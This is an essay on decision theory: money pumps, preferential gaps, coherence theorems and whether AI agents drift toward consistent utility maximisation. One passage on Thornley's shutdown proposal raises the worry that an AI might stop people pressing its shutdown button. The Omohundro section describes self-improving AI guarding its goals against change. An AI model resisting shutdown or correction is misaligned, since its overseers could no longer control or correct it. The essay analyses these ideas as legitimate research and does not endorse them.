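For preferences, the counterpart of the Dutch book is the money pump. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who is considering three jobs:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B, because the higher rank is worth a small cut in pay, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. Suppose the dean has offered her A and charges a dollar for each change to the contract. She pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She is back at A with three dollars less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

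Her preferences don't determine which job is best, but she prefers getting A for free to getting it for three dollars, so she has done worse by her own values than she could have.

### Looking ahead

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees where the trades are leading can refuse to go along. The pump has to work on an academic who knows about all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. Suppose she knows that the dean will make three offers, each one only if she accepts the one before. She can work backwards from the last:

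1. At the third offer she would have B and would pay to swap it for A.
2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A, three dollars poorer. She prefers to keep C, so she would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for a dollar. She prefers this to A, so she accepts.

She makes one trade that she likes and then stops, so the pump fails even though her preferences are still circular.

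In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a more persistent exploiter, who repeats an offer when the agent refuses it. But that pump works only if the agent expects to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, and a mistake might give her reason to doubt that she will. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) found a pump that avoids this problem. The academic again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the negotiation.

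1. The dean offers to let her keep A if she pays him a dollar.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C at no charge.

She could keep A for nothing by refusing all three. But she knows that at the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore really be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between A for a dollar and B for nothing. She would rather have A, so she pays a dollar to keep a job she already had.

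This argument works even if she wouldn't trust herself after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She could then refuse it and reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and she would take B for the reason just given. But she prefers getting A for a dollar to getting B, so refusing the first offer can't be rational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the pump so that it takes more than a million dollars. The first offer is A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, and so on round the circle until the price reaches one cent. By the same reasoning, the academic takes the first offer. But there are over a hundred million offers, and she would have to keep her circular preferences at every price, which someone choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000 surely wouldn't do.

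The basic pump is much more plausible, but it still assumes that her preferences stay the same during the negotiation and that she prefers A to B by enough to pay a dollar to trade B for A. Circular preferences are also easier to exploit than preferential gaps, since an agent that can't compare two options isn't forced to accept a trade between them.

### Sticking to a plan

Another assumption is that the academic considers only what she can still get each time she decides. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a rational agent can instead be resolute, which means choosing a plan and carrying it out even when she would choose differently if she were starting again. The academic could resolve to refuse all three offers, and she would then keep A for free.

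She would still need some way to choose a plan, because for each job there is another that she prefers. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses one rule, which is to reject an option if another is better than it and also better than everything it beats. This rules out A for a dollar, because A for free is better than that and also better than B. It allows A, B and C, so she could plan to get any of them. But she would also have to keep to her plan. If she applied the rule again at each step of the ordinary pump, she could set out to get B and then, once she had it, pay to swap it for A.

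Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and holds as a principle that only what lies ahead should matter. When the dean makes his third offer, the first two are gone, and the academic prefers C to A. If she refuses C, either she is acting against her preference or her plan has changed it. If the plan has changed it, she has avoided the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, as the argument concludes she should.

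This is a serious objection if the question is whether her preferences are rational. But resoluteness does seem to let her keep those preferences without losing money. People do keep resolutions they feel tempted to break, and an academic who can do this ends up a dollar richer than one who can't. Her actions have to be consistent with her plans, but her preferences among the three jobs can stay circular.

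She might also say that she cares about more than the job and the dollar. Paying for a job she could have had for free would make her feel like a fool, and she might prefer B to that. Gustafsson answers that if we let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices will count as inconsistent. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he denies that it is rational to care about this one. The restriction seems necessary for a theory of rationality. But many people hate being exploited, and that feeling would protect them from the dean whether or not it is rational.

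### If nobody offers the trades

The simplest objection is that deans don't behave like this. To run the pump, the dean has to know the academic's preferences, have all three jobs to offer, and want her money more than he wants to fill a particular post. The academic also has to keep trading, but after one round most people would notice that they were back where they started and stop.

Gustafsson accepts that such situations may be rare, and says his argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. His principle is that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. Otherwise a person's rationality would depend on luck, such as whether she met a dishonest dean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says the trouble with incoherent credences can't be that they lead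 to losses, since the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker. They leave her open to a sure loss in a way that coherent credences don't.

These arguments therefore show that an inconsistent agent could suffer a loss, but not that it will. That may be enough for a theory of ideal rationality, but the claim that intelligence requires consistency needs more, because an agent's success depends on the situations it meets. If the academic has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a dean who would take three dollars from her, her circular preferences cost her three tenths of a cent on average, and the time she would spend sorting them out could easily be worth more than that. For an agent that traded all day against opponents looking for such mistakes, the expected loss could far outweigh the effort of avoiding it.

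## Must an agent rank all its values on one scale to avoid defeating itself?

The woman who can't compare her job offers in Oslo and Lisbon has no circular preferences, but no utility function fits her. A utility function would have to give both jobs the same number, because she prefers neither. If the Oslo job paid an extra 100 euros, she still couldn't rank it against the Lisbon job, so it would have to get that number too, although she prefers it to the original Oslo job. Some AI researchers argue that an agent is liable to defeat its own ends unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. If they are right, her failure to compare the two jobs is as much a fault as the academic's circular preferences.

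### One price for a life

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he spends more money to save fewer people. To avoid such mistakes, he must act as if he had a fixed price for a life and buy whatever saves lives for less, even if he has no price in mind or finds the idea offensive.

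The argument still works if Robert values some lives more than others. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and then twice gives up saving a child to save two old people. He has saved as many children as if he had made none of these trades, but four more old people have died. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because Robert could have done better in one respect he cares about and no worse in any other. He concludes that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it measured everything it wants on one scale. He thinks a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this and extends it to uncertain outcomes.

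Others have predicted from this that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because they won't pursue dominated strategies. Bales examines this prediction in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. Yudkowsky admits, for example, that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He adds that a machine much cleverer than people might still look coherent to us, because we couldn't spot its mistakes.

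The hospital example shows that Robert must stick to one rate of exchange within his budget, but not that he must have one before he starts. Suppose he can't say whether a child's life is worth two old people's lives or four. He could pick three and plan the whole budget at that rate, and he would waste lives only if he changed the rate halfway through.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for the argument shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

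The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, and completeness is one of its axioms. The only reason it gives an agent to compare Oslo with Lisbon is that she won't be an expected utility maximiser otherwise. One reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* agrees that this theorem isn't the main one behind the argument, and doubts that it should count as a coherence theorem.

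The Dutch book theorem is about sure losses, but it restricts only credences. The woman with the job offers could have coherent credences about the weather, the rent and her career in each city, and still prefer neither job to the other.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a commuter sees a forecast each morning that is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. She rates a dry day without an umbrella 10, a dry day with one 6, a rainy day with one 8, and a rainy day without one 0.

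| Policy | Average result if it rains | Average result if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it when the forecast is rain | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Take it when the forecast is dry | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is dry is a dominated policy, because following the forecast does better whether or not it rains. Each of the other policies is best for some credence in rain. Never taking the umbrella is best below one ninth, following the forecast is best between one ninth and two thirds, and always taking it is best above two thirds. The theorem generalises this. Roughly, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of credences.

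However, the theorem assumes that the commuter can already compare getting soaked with carrying an umbrella for nothing. If she couldn't, she would have no ratings to put in the table.

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One of them, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, in which a coherence theorem links some way of "shooting yourself in the foot" to some kind of incoherence. That description covers the Dutch book theorem and a proof that an agent with circular preferences can lose money. Thornley answered that people may use the term as they like, but that the prediction about AI needs a theorem of the stronger kind. He seems right. Another critic offered a small theorem about an agent that has a price for switching between any two situations, but such an agent already has complete preferences.

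### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Completeness therefore needs another defence, and a common one, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), is that people do make choices in the end. But if the woman tosses a coin and goes to Oslo, that doesn't show that she found the jobs exactly equal. The same paper lists economists, including Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley, who have argued that rationality doesn't require completeness.

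The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known example in 1986 of a person who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career might be better for them, and a slightly better legal career might still not be better than the musical one. In that case the original two careers can't be equal, because improving one of two equal options would make it the better one. Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable, meaning that reason doesn't rank them. He also thought that some values depend on refusing to make certain comparisons, so that someone who would sell a friendship at the right price doesn't fully understand what a friend is.

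Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but denies that this makes them incomparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. She calls them "on a par". Her argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else, which makes some philosophers suspect that "more creative" is just vague.

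Whoever is right, a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, so the chooser has a preferential gap. Having such a gap isn't contradictory. The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences can be extended to a complete, transitive ranking exactly when they contain no circle of "at least as good as" judgments that includes at least one strict preference. The woman's preferences contain no such circle, so she could rank Lisbon above both Oslo jobs, below both, or between them without reversing any preference she has now.

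### From Oslo to Lisbon and back

Consistent preferences might still lead to losses. In 1997 Chang described a money pump for people with preferential gaps. The woman holds the offer of the better-paid Oslo job. She can swap it for the Lisbon job, and then swap the Lisbon job for the worse-paid Oslo job. She has no preference against either swap, so she might make both and end up 100 euros a year poorer than if she had done nothing.

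Thornley suggests that she follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still swap A for B, but after giving up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps B. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own values, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

The rule never makes her act against a preference as long as her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. It could do so only if it ruled out some job because she had turned down a better one earlier, and left her only with a job she liked even less. Every job still available would then be worse than the one she had turned down, so if she had known about the offers in advance, she would have taken that job when she could.

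The offers can also come in the reverse order. Suppose she starts with A-minus and can swap it for B, and then B for A. If she accepts only trades for something she prefers, she will refuse B and miss the extra 100 euros. Thornley therefore proposed a broader rule, under which she considers every series of trades open to her, discards any that would leave her with something worse than another series would, and picks freely among the rest. She will then end up with either A or B.

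Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent following a rule of this kind, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent discards any available plan that is worse than another, along with any that it ranks exactly equal to a discarded one. Among those left, it avoids plans worse than one it could have had earlier. The result holds even if the agent's preferences have gaps and are not transitive, provided they contain no circle of the kind Bossert and Suzumura ruled out.

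The result covers agents that know all their future offers, and agents that face chance events if they know what might happen and how likely it is. An agent that gets an offer it never imagined may wish it had chosen differently, but the same is true of an agent with complete preferences.

### A contract about pizza

Even if gaps don't cause losses, an agent might gain by removing them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer it. They rate three of the toppings as follows.

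| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose that over a hundred dinners they then change mushroom to anchovy ten times and anchovy to pepperoni ten times. They eat anchovy as often as before, but at ten dinners they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both prefer. If one kind of offer is more common, they can accept only a random selection of those offers so that the numbers of swaps still match.

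John and David can also represent two ways one person might weigh her values. Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers option A to option B but has a gap between A and C and between B and C, it can gain by committing in advance to trade-offs that fill the gaps. An agent with no such trio of options already acts like a utility maximiser.

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the pair do badly only because they consider one swap at a time. If they knew that they could go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, his rule would have them make both swaps or stop at anchovy, without needing a contract. If they didn't know, they would be like someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket, and would see no reason to change their preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing exactly which trades it will be offered. Thornley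 said that such an agent could treat the uncertain offers as a gamble and plan for them.

An agent that plans for every offer it might receive can probably get most of the gains from the contract, but it must then trade off its values at a fairly steady rate throughout the plan, as Robert does with his budget. To be efficient, an agent may therefore have to act as if it had one scale while it carries out a plan, even if its values didn't determine that scale.

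The contract also depends on conditions that Wentworth and Lorell partly acknowledge. The two people must expect roughly the same offers, because otherwise they may not agree on a fair exchange of vetoes. Another commenter added that the trades must be reversible, so the contract wouldn't work for two castaways if only one of them could survive.

### Letting the past decide

Thornley's rule makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. If two women with identical preferences must choose today between B and A-minus, and one of them turned down A yesterday, the rule requires her to take B, while the other may take either. Gustafsson, who thinks that only what lies ahead should matter, can object to this rule as he objected to resolute choice. But resolute choice requires the academic to refuse a job she prefers, whereas here the past only breaks a tie, although the woman must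 remember what she has turned down.

The rule might also fill some of her gaps when she meets surprises. If A-minus came as a surprise after she had swapped A for B, the rule would make her refuse it, just as if she had always preferred B. Petersen proves that no number of surprises can make her choices look like those of someone with complete preferences if the surprises involve only options she already knew about. If new options appear, he proves that some gaps always survive, provided that all the options can be sorted into groups so that options are comparable within a group but never across groups.

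That condition excludes many ordinary gaps. The woman can compare the Oslo job with the same job at a million euros a year, and she can compare the million-euro job with Lisbon, so all three would have to be in one group. But she can't compare the original Oslo job with Lisbon, so this guarantee doesn't apply to her.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth makes a broader objection. He argues that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking something doesn't mean preferring it. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but tomorrow it may choose the water. Repeated choices can also reveal the difference between picking and preferring. Someone might swap a job in Oslo for one in Lisbon, swap back,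 and then refuse the Lisbon job with an extra 100 euros. If each choice reflected a complete ranking of the jobs, the two swaps would show that she was indifferent between them, and she would have to accept Lisbon with the extra money.

This matters to Thornley and Petersen because of a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control. A system with no preference between earlier and later shutdown might not spend resources on influencing the timing. Wentworth worries that once such a system had settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it would try to stop people from pressing it. Petersen accepts that gaps in preference aren't enough to prevent this, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

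### Gaps and gambles

Gaps in a ranking cause more trouble when chance is involved. Suppose the woman has A-minus, and swapping it for B would give her an even chance of later swapping B for A. She would end up with either A, which is better than A-minus, or B, which isn't comparable with it. It seems that she ought to swap, on the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it might turn out better and can't turn out worse.

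Thornley showed that this principle leads in a circle. Each row below lists the possible outcomes of a coin toss, as changes in yearly pay.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon | Lisbon |
| 2 | Lisbon − 100 | Oslo + 100 |
| 3 | Oslo | Oslo |
| 4 | Oslo − 100 | Lisbon + 100 |

Option 1 is better than option 2 if the coin lands heads, and not comparable with it if the coin lands tails, so the principle favours option 1. In the same way, it favours option 2 over option 3, option 3 over option 4, and option 4 over option 1. A person whose ranking of values has gaps must therefore either reject a principle that looks like common sense or have circular preferences.

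Other plausible principles conflict too. Suppose the Oslo job scores 10 for pay and 0 for closeness to her family, the Lisbon job scores 0 and 10, and a job in Berlin scores 4 and 4. She can't say how much pay matters compared with family, so she has a gap between Berlin and each of the others. But a coin toss between Oslo and Lisbon averages 5 on both scores, which beats Berlin. If she goes by averages, she prefers the toss to Berlin, even though she prefers neither Oslo nor Lisbon to Berlin. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that people whose preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that if they prefer one gamble to another, they must prefer at least one possible result of the first to a possible result of the second.

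In another puzzle, a coin toss has put the Oslo contract in one of two envelopes and the Lisbon contract in the other, and someone then adds 100 euros to the left one. Both envelopes have the same chance of holding each contract, but the left one also holds the money. Yet however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she must prefer the left envelope anyway.

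A person with complete preferences avoids all these conflicts, which is a real advantage of a single scale. But the argument from dominated strategies was supposed to show that a person without one has to lose money, and the woman can avoid that. She must instead give up a principle that many people find plausible, and philosophers disagree about which one.

### A utility function for any behaviour

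The AI researcher Rohin Shah also objected in 2018 that even if every capable agent maximised expected utility, knowing this would not help us predict what it would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, the academic who pays three dollars to return to the job she started with maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which she makes those three payments and 0 to all others. This doesn't contradict Thornley, who was discussing preferences among outcomes such as jobs, because the function doesn't rank the three jobs.

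Wentworth replied that the theorems do have content once we say what the agent is using up and what it is trying to get, and that they could even make predictions about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agreed, but said this was an extra assumption that nobody could derive just from the fact that a system was intelligent.

Wentworth and Lorell published a toy theorem in 2024 that avoids the problem by assigning value only to the agent's final state. Suppose someone can move between any of three flats each year and cares only about which one she has at the end. Her policy is always to stay where she is. Staying in the first flat is best only if it is at least as good as the other two, and the same goes for the second and the third. Her policy can therefore be best only if all three flats are equally good. The theorem is that some policies, like hers, maximise no utility function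 over final states except the trivial one that gives every state the same value.

So the claim that an agent maximises a non-trivial utility function over final states does rule something out, but such a function may leave out things the agent cares about, such as keeping a promise to a landlord on the way to the final state. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent defeats its own ends if it doesn't maximise such a function. Someone with preferential gaps between the three flats might also stay wherever she was, and she would never end up in a flat she liked less than another she could have had.

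## Do inconsistent agents become consistent over time, or break down?

Arguments about money pumps usually treat an agent's preferences as fixed, but real agents change. An agent might notice that its preferences clash and repair them. Competitors might ruin inconsistent agents, or engineers might discard them, leaving mostly consistent ones. Or someone might reflect on a jumble of values and organize them around a few principles. If these processes were strong enough, inconsistency would be temporary, and agents would tend to become more consistent as they became more intelligent. But an agent might also stay inconsistent indefinitely, or lose so much that it could no longer function.

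### Preferences that reverse with time

Suppose a woman can have 100 euros in 10 days or 120 euros in 12 days. She values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days, so her valuations change as the dates approach.

| When she compares them | 100 euros on day 10 | 120 euros on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100/11 = 9.1 | 120/13 = 9.2 |
| Day 1 | 100/10 = 10 | 120/12 = 10 |
| Day 5 | 100/6 = 16.7 | 120/8 = 15 |
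| Day 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 120/3 = 40 |

Today she prefers to wait for the larger sum. Tomorrow she will be indifferent, and after that she will prefer the smaller sum, so if she can still choose on day 10, she will take the 100 euros.

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that people avoid reversals like this if each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. At 5% a day, the two extra days would reduce the 120 euros to about 108, so she would always prefer to wait. At 10% a day, they would reduce it to about 97, so she would always prefer the 100. Under her formula, though, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces it by only about 8%.

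Strotz pointed out that someone who foresees a reversal has a reason to commit herself in advance. The woman knows that if she does nothing she will take the 100 euros, which are worth 9.09 euros to her today. A contract that commits her to the 120 euros is worth 9.23 euros, so she would pay up to 14 cents for it now, but by tomorrow she would pay nothing.

An agent may not need much intelligence to restrict its own future choices. In 1974 the psychologist George Ainslie gave ten pigeons a key that brought a little food at once if they pecked it, and more food later if they didn't. Most nearly always pecked it. But when they could peck a key of another colour beforehand to keep the first key from appearing, three of the ten consistently did so.

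The contract settles what the woman will do, but her preferences still conflict. On day 10 she would pay up to 60 euros to get out of it. A dealer could sell her the contract for 10 cents today and a release for 50 euros on day 10. She would be left with less than 50 euros, when she could have had 100 by doing nothing. If she foresees this too, she will want a contract that nobody can cancel.

She might do better to change how she values rewards. By her present standards, the best change would be to keep today's weights, so that a euro on day 10 always counted for 1/11 and a euro on day 12 for 1/13. Her preference for the 120 euros would then never reverse. She would also be reflectively stable, meaning that, by the standards she then held, she would not want to change her beliefs, values or decision rule. But if she made the same change on day 5 instead, she would fix a preference for the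 100 euros. She would be equally consistent either way, so which preference she ends up with depends only on when she makes the change.

### A machine that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that self-repair leads to full consistency. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that AI systems able to improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them would protect those functions from change. He explained the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using a chess-playing robot as his main example. It goes roughly like this:

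1. A change to the robot's program affects everything it does afterwards. An improvement keeps paying off, but a change that subtly altered its goals would do lasting harm by its present standards. The robot therefore has a reason to study itself closely before changing anything.
2. If the robot is also supposed to play checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters. A utility function records the answer clearly, which helps later versions of the robot to serve its present goals.
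3. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing by its own values.
4. Markets and evolution remove only the flaws that competitors are exploiting now. A machine that can examine its own design can look for every possible flaw, and has a reason to remove each one unless the repair costs too much.
5. Once it has a utility function, it will protect it, because a future self with other goals would serve the present ones badly. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books, the agent would work against everything it had cared about.

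Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the last step. For example, an agent might gain by making itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting others know, because that would deter them from attacking.

The third step claims more than the theorems prove, since an agent with preferential gaps can avoid such losses. Protecting one's goals can also conflict with rewriting them as a utility function. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that a utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might leave some out, and if it then protected the function from change, it might never recover them. An agent that cares about keeping its values may therefore have good reason not to rewrite them as a utility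 function.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could develop in the way Omohundro describes, but they don't think he shows that it is likely. They point out that most people rarely try to become more rational, and that some have opposed it on principle, such as the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. A commenter replied that people have short lives and learning takes them a lot of effort, so they may meet their goals well enough without improving themselves. That is a fair point about people, and an AI might be able to change itself with much less effort. The case for self-repair therefore depends on how much effort each repair takes.

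### The pressure to change

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure on an agent to change depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on what an observer could read into its behaviour. She is responding to Rohin Shah's observation that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, which can seem to imply that no agent is ever under pressure to change. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The two cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

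Her other example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. Suppose the assistant values the membership, the classes and the money, but weighs them differently each time. It has then wasted at least a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. An observer could instead say the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases, in which case it wasted nothing.

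Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed, meaning that they push more steadily towards particular outcomes. Suppose an agent sometimes trades fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for ten blue ones, so it loses five blue balls whenever it does both. It would probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal instead. Once it stops undoing its own trades, it will get more of what it wants.

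She calls this only a force, and says nobody knows how strong it is. It can work only if the agent or its makers can notice the inconsistency, care about it and correct it. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, but many still violate the independence axiom when they choose between certain gambles.

### Which preference should go?

The exchange rate for red balls is an easy case because there is a natural compromise between ten and fifteen, whereas a circular preference has no such compromise. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and wastes time and energy driving between them.

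She can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. If she goes through them in turn and keeps each one unless it clashes with those she has already kept, she will reverse the last one.

| The preference she examines last | The ranking she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Chicago over Memphis | Memphis, New York, Chicago |
| Memphis over New York | New York, Chicago, Memphis |
| New York over Chicago | Chicago, Memphis, New York |

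All three rankings are consistent, but the first puts Memphis at the top, the second New York and the third Chicago. She can't use her old preferences to choose between the rankings, because her preferences among those cities are circular. More information might help if it showed that she preferred Chicago to Memphis only because she was wrong about the rents, or that this preference was much weaker than the others. But she can't tell from the circle alone which preference to drop.

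Bales points out that an agent can also see a repair to its own preferences as damage. If the woman ends up ranking Memphis above Chicago, she may later pay to move from Chicago to Memphis, which is worse by her present preferences. Similarly, if an AI designs a more consistent successor, the successor may spend resources on things the original didn't want. Grace also doubts that there is always a right way to repair incoherent preferences, or that a truly incoherent agent should always want to. Even if we were sure that such an agent would become consistent, we couldn't predict what it would value.

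### What competition leaves alone

Competition and training can favor consistency even when an agent doesn't want to change. An agent that keeps losing money will have less influence than one that doesn't, and developers will abandon systems that waste their users' money. Grace notes that this pressure can also affect an agent whose own preferences are consistent. Suppose an AI will pay more for a red ball on Tuesdays than on other days, while its owner always refuses to pay $13. If it buys her one for $15 on a Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have, and she has a reason to modify it.

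Bales doubts that pressures like these would make advanced AI immune to exploitation, partly because successful organisations don't seem to be immune. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director is consistent. Suppose three directors are considering whether to cut prices, build a factory or buy a rival.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
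|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Buy a rival | Cut prices | Build a factory |
| Bob | Cut prices | Build a factory | Buy a rival |
| Carol | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Cut prices |

Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice and Bob would vote to cut prices rather than build a factory, Bob and Carol would vote to build a factory rather than buy a rival, and Carol and Alice would vote to buy a rival rather than cut prices. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. Firms with boards like this survive in highly competitive markets, so either the danger from such cycles must be small or majority voting must have advantages that outweigh it.

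Money pumps are probably a small danger because they are hard to set up, and someone who wants to exploit a firm can usually do it more easily by lying, using economic power or knowing more about the market. An agent that satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory would still be vulnerable to all three. Bales suggests that developers might therefore do better to improve an AI's understanding of finance than to remove every flaw in its preferences. Full consistency would also take an enormous amount of computation unless the AI described the world in very coarse terms.

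He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He thinks it more plausible that AI systems will come closer to consistency, especially in situations they often face and where somebody is likely to exploit them. Armstrong and colleagues similarly say that people fall for extended warranties and other marketing tricks but don't usually lose money the same way repeatedly. They add that an expected utility maximiser would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet needn't.

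Training should have similar limits. If engineers reward a system for its results on certain tasks, training will tend to remove inconsistencies that lower those results but may leave the rest. Competition could even favour some inconsistencies. Grace mentions that hypocrisy can benefit social animals, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a group might accept some irrationality for the sake of cohesion.

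### When the parts disagree

The board would also have trouble making its preferences consistent. It could adopt a fixed ranking of the three plans, but whichever plan it put first, two of the three directors would prefer another. If it put price cuts first, for example, Alice and Carol would vote to replace them with buying a rival. The directors could give one of them the final say, but each wants a different plan to win, so they would likely disagree about whom to choose. Omohundro noted that the irrationality of a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational.

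Something similar may happen within one person. Suppose a woman's ambition largely determines what she thinks about. She may never think about her friendships long enough to notice that she is neglecting them, even though she would regret it if she noticed. The conflict lasts because her ambition also controls her attention. Giving other motives more control over her attention might help, but then any of them could come to dominate in the same way.

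Conflicts like these can stop an agent from acting, as in the parked car, or make it undo its own work. Grace describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities, so that it tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next. The company wastes a lot of effort, but it fails only if it wastes more than it can afford. Similarly, Omohundro's driver would run out of fuel only if nothing interrupted her. An agent with a steady supply of resources and varied surroundings could continue for a long time without resolving its conflicts or breaking down.

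### Fewer and simpler values

Reflection may also change an agent's values when nobody is exploiting it. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader value, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. For instance, someone who worries about rivers, forests and whales may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Utilitarians go much further and treat most of their moral intuitions as rough guides to a single aim, maximising welfare.

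Ngo thinks the appeal of simplicity drives this process and that a wish to preserve existing values, which he calls conservatism, holds it back. Utilitarianism is simple, but accepting it means giving up intuitions that most people want to keep, so few adopt it. The drive is often weak outside morality. Hardly anyone, for example, tries to systematise their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. A person who cares about friendship in general may come to care mainly about a few friends, and an AI that has learned to seek resources might come to seek only money if that is the only resource in its later training.

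A commenter on Ngo's post objected that an agent with several basic values has no reason to replace them with another. If someone values honesty and kindness for their own sake, and maximising welfare is usually both honest and kind, she can use that principle as a shortcut and check occasionally that it still serves those values. Ngo replied that the old values often don't determine what to do. If a friend asks her opinion of his terrible novel, honesty and kindness conflict, and she may have no procedure for deciding between them unless she adopts a broader principle.

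However, she could also decide that kindness wins if the novel is already in print. Another commenter compared this to chess players, whose simple rules about the value of each piece gain more and more exceptions as they improve. Someone with many values and a settled way of trading them off can be as consistent as a utilitarian, so becoming consistent doesn't require having fewer values.

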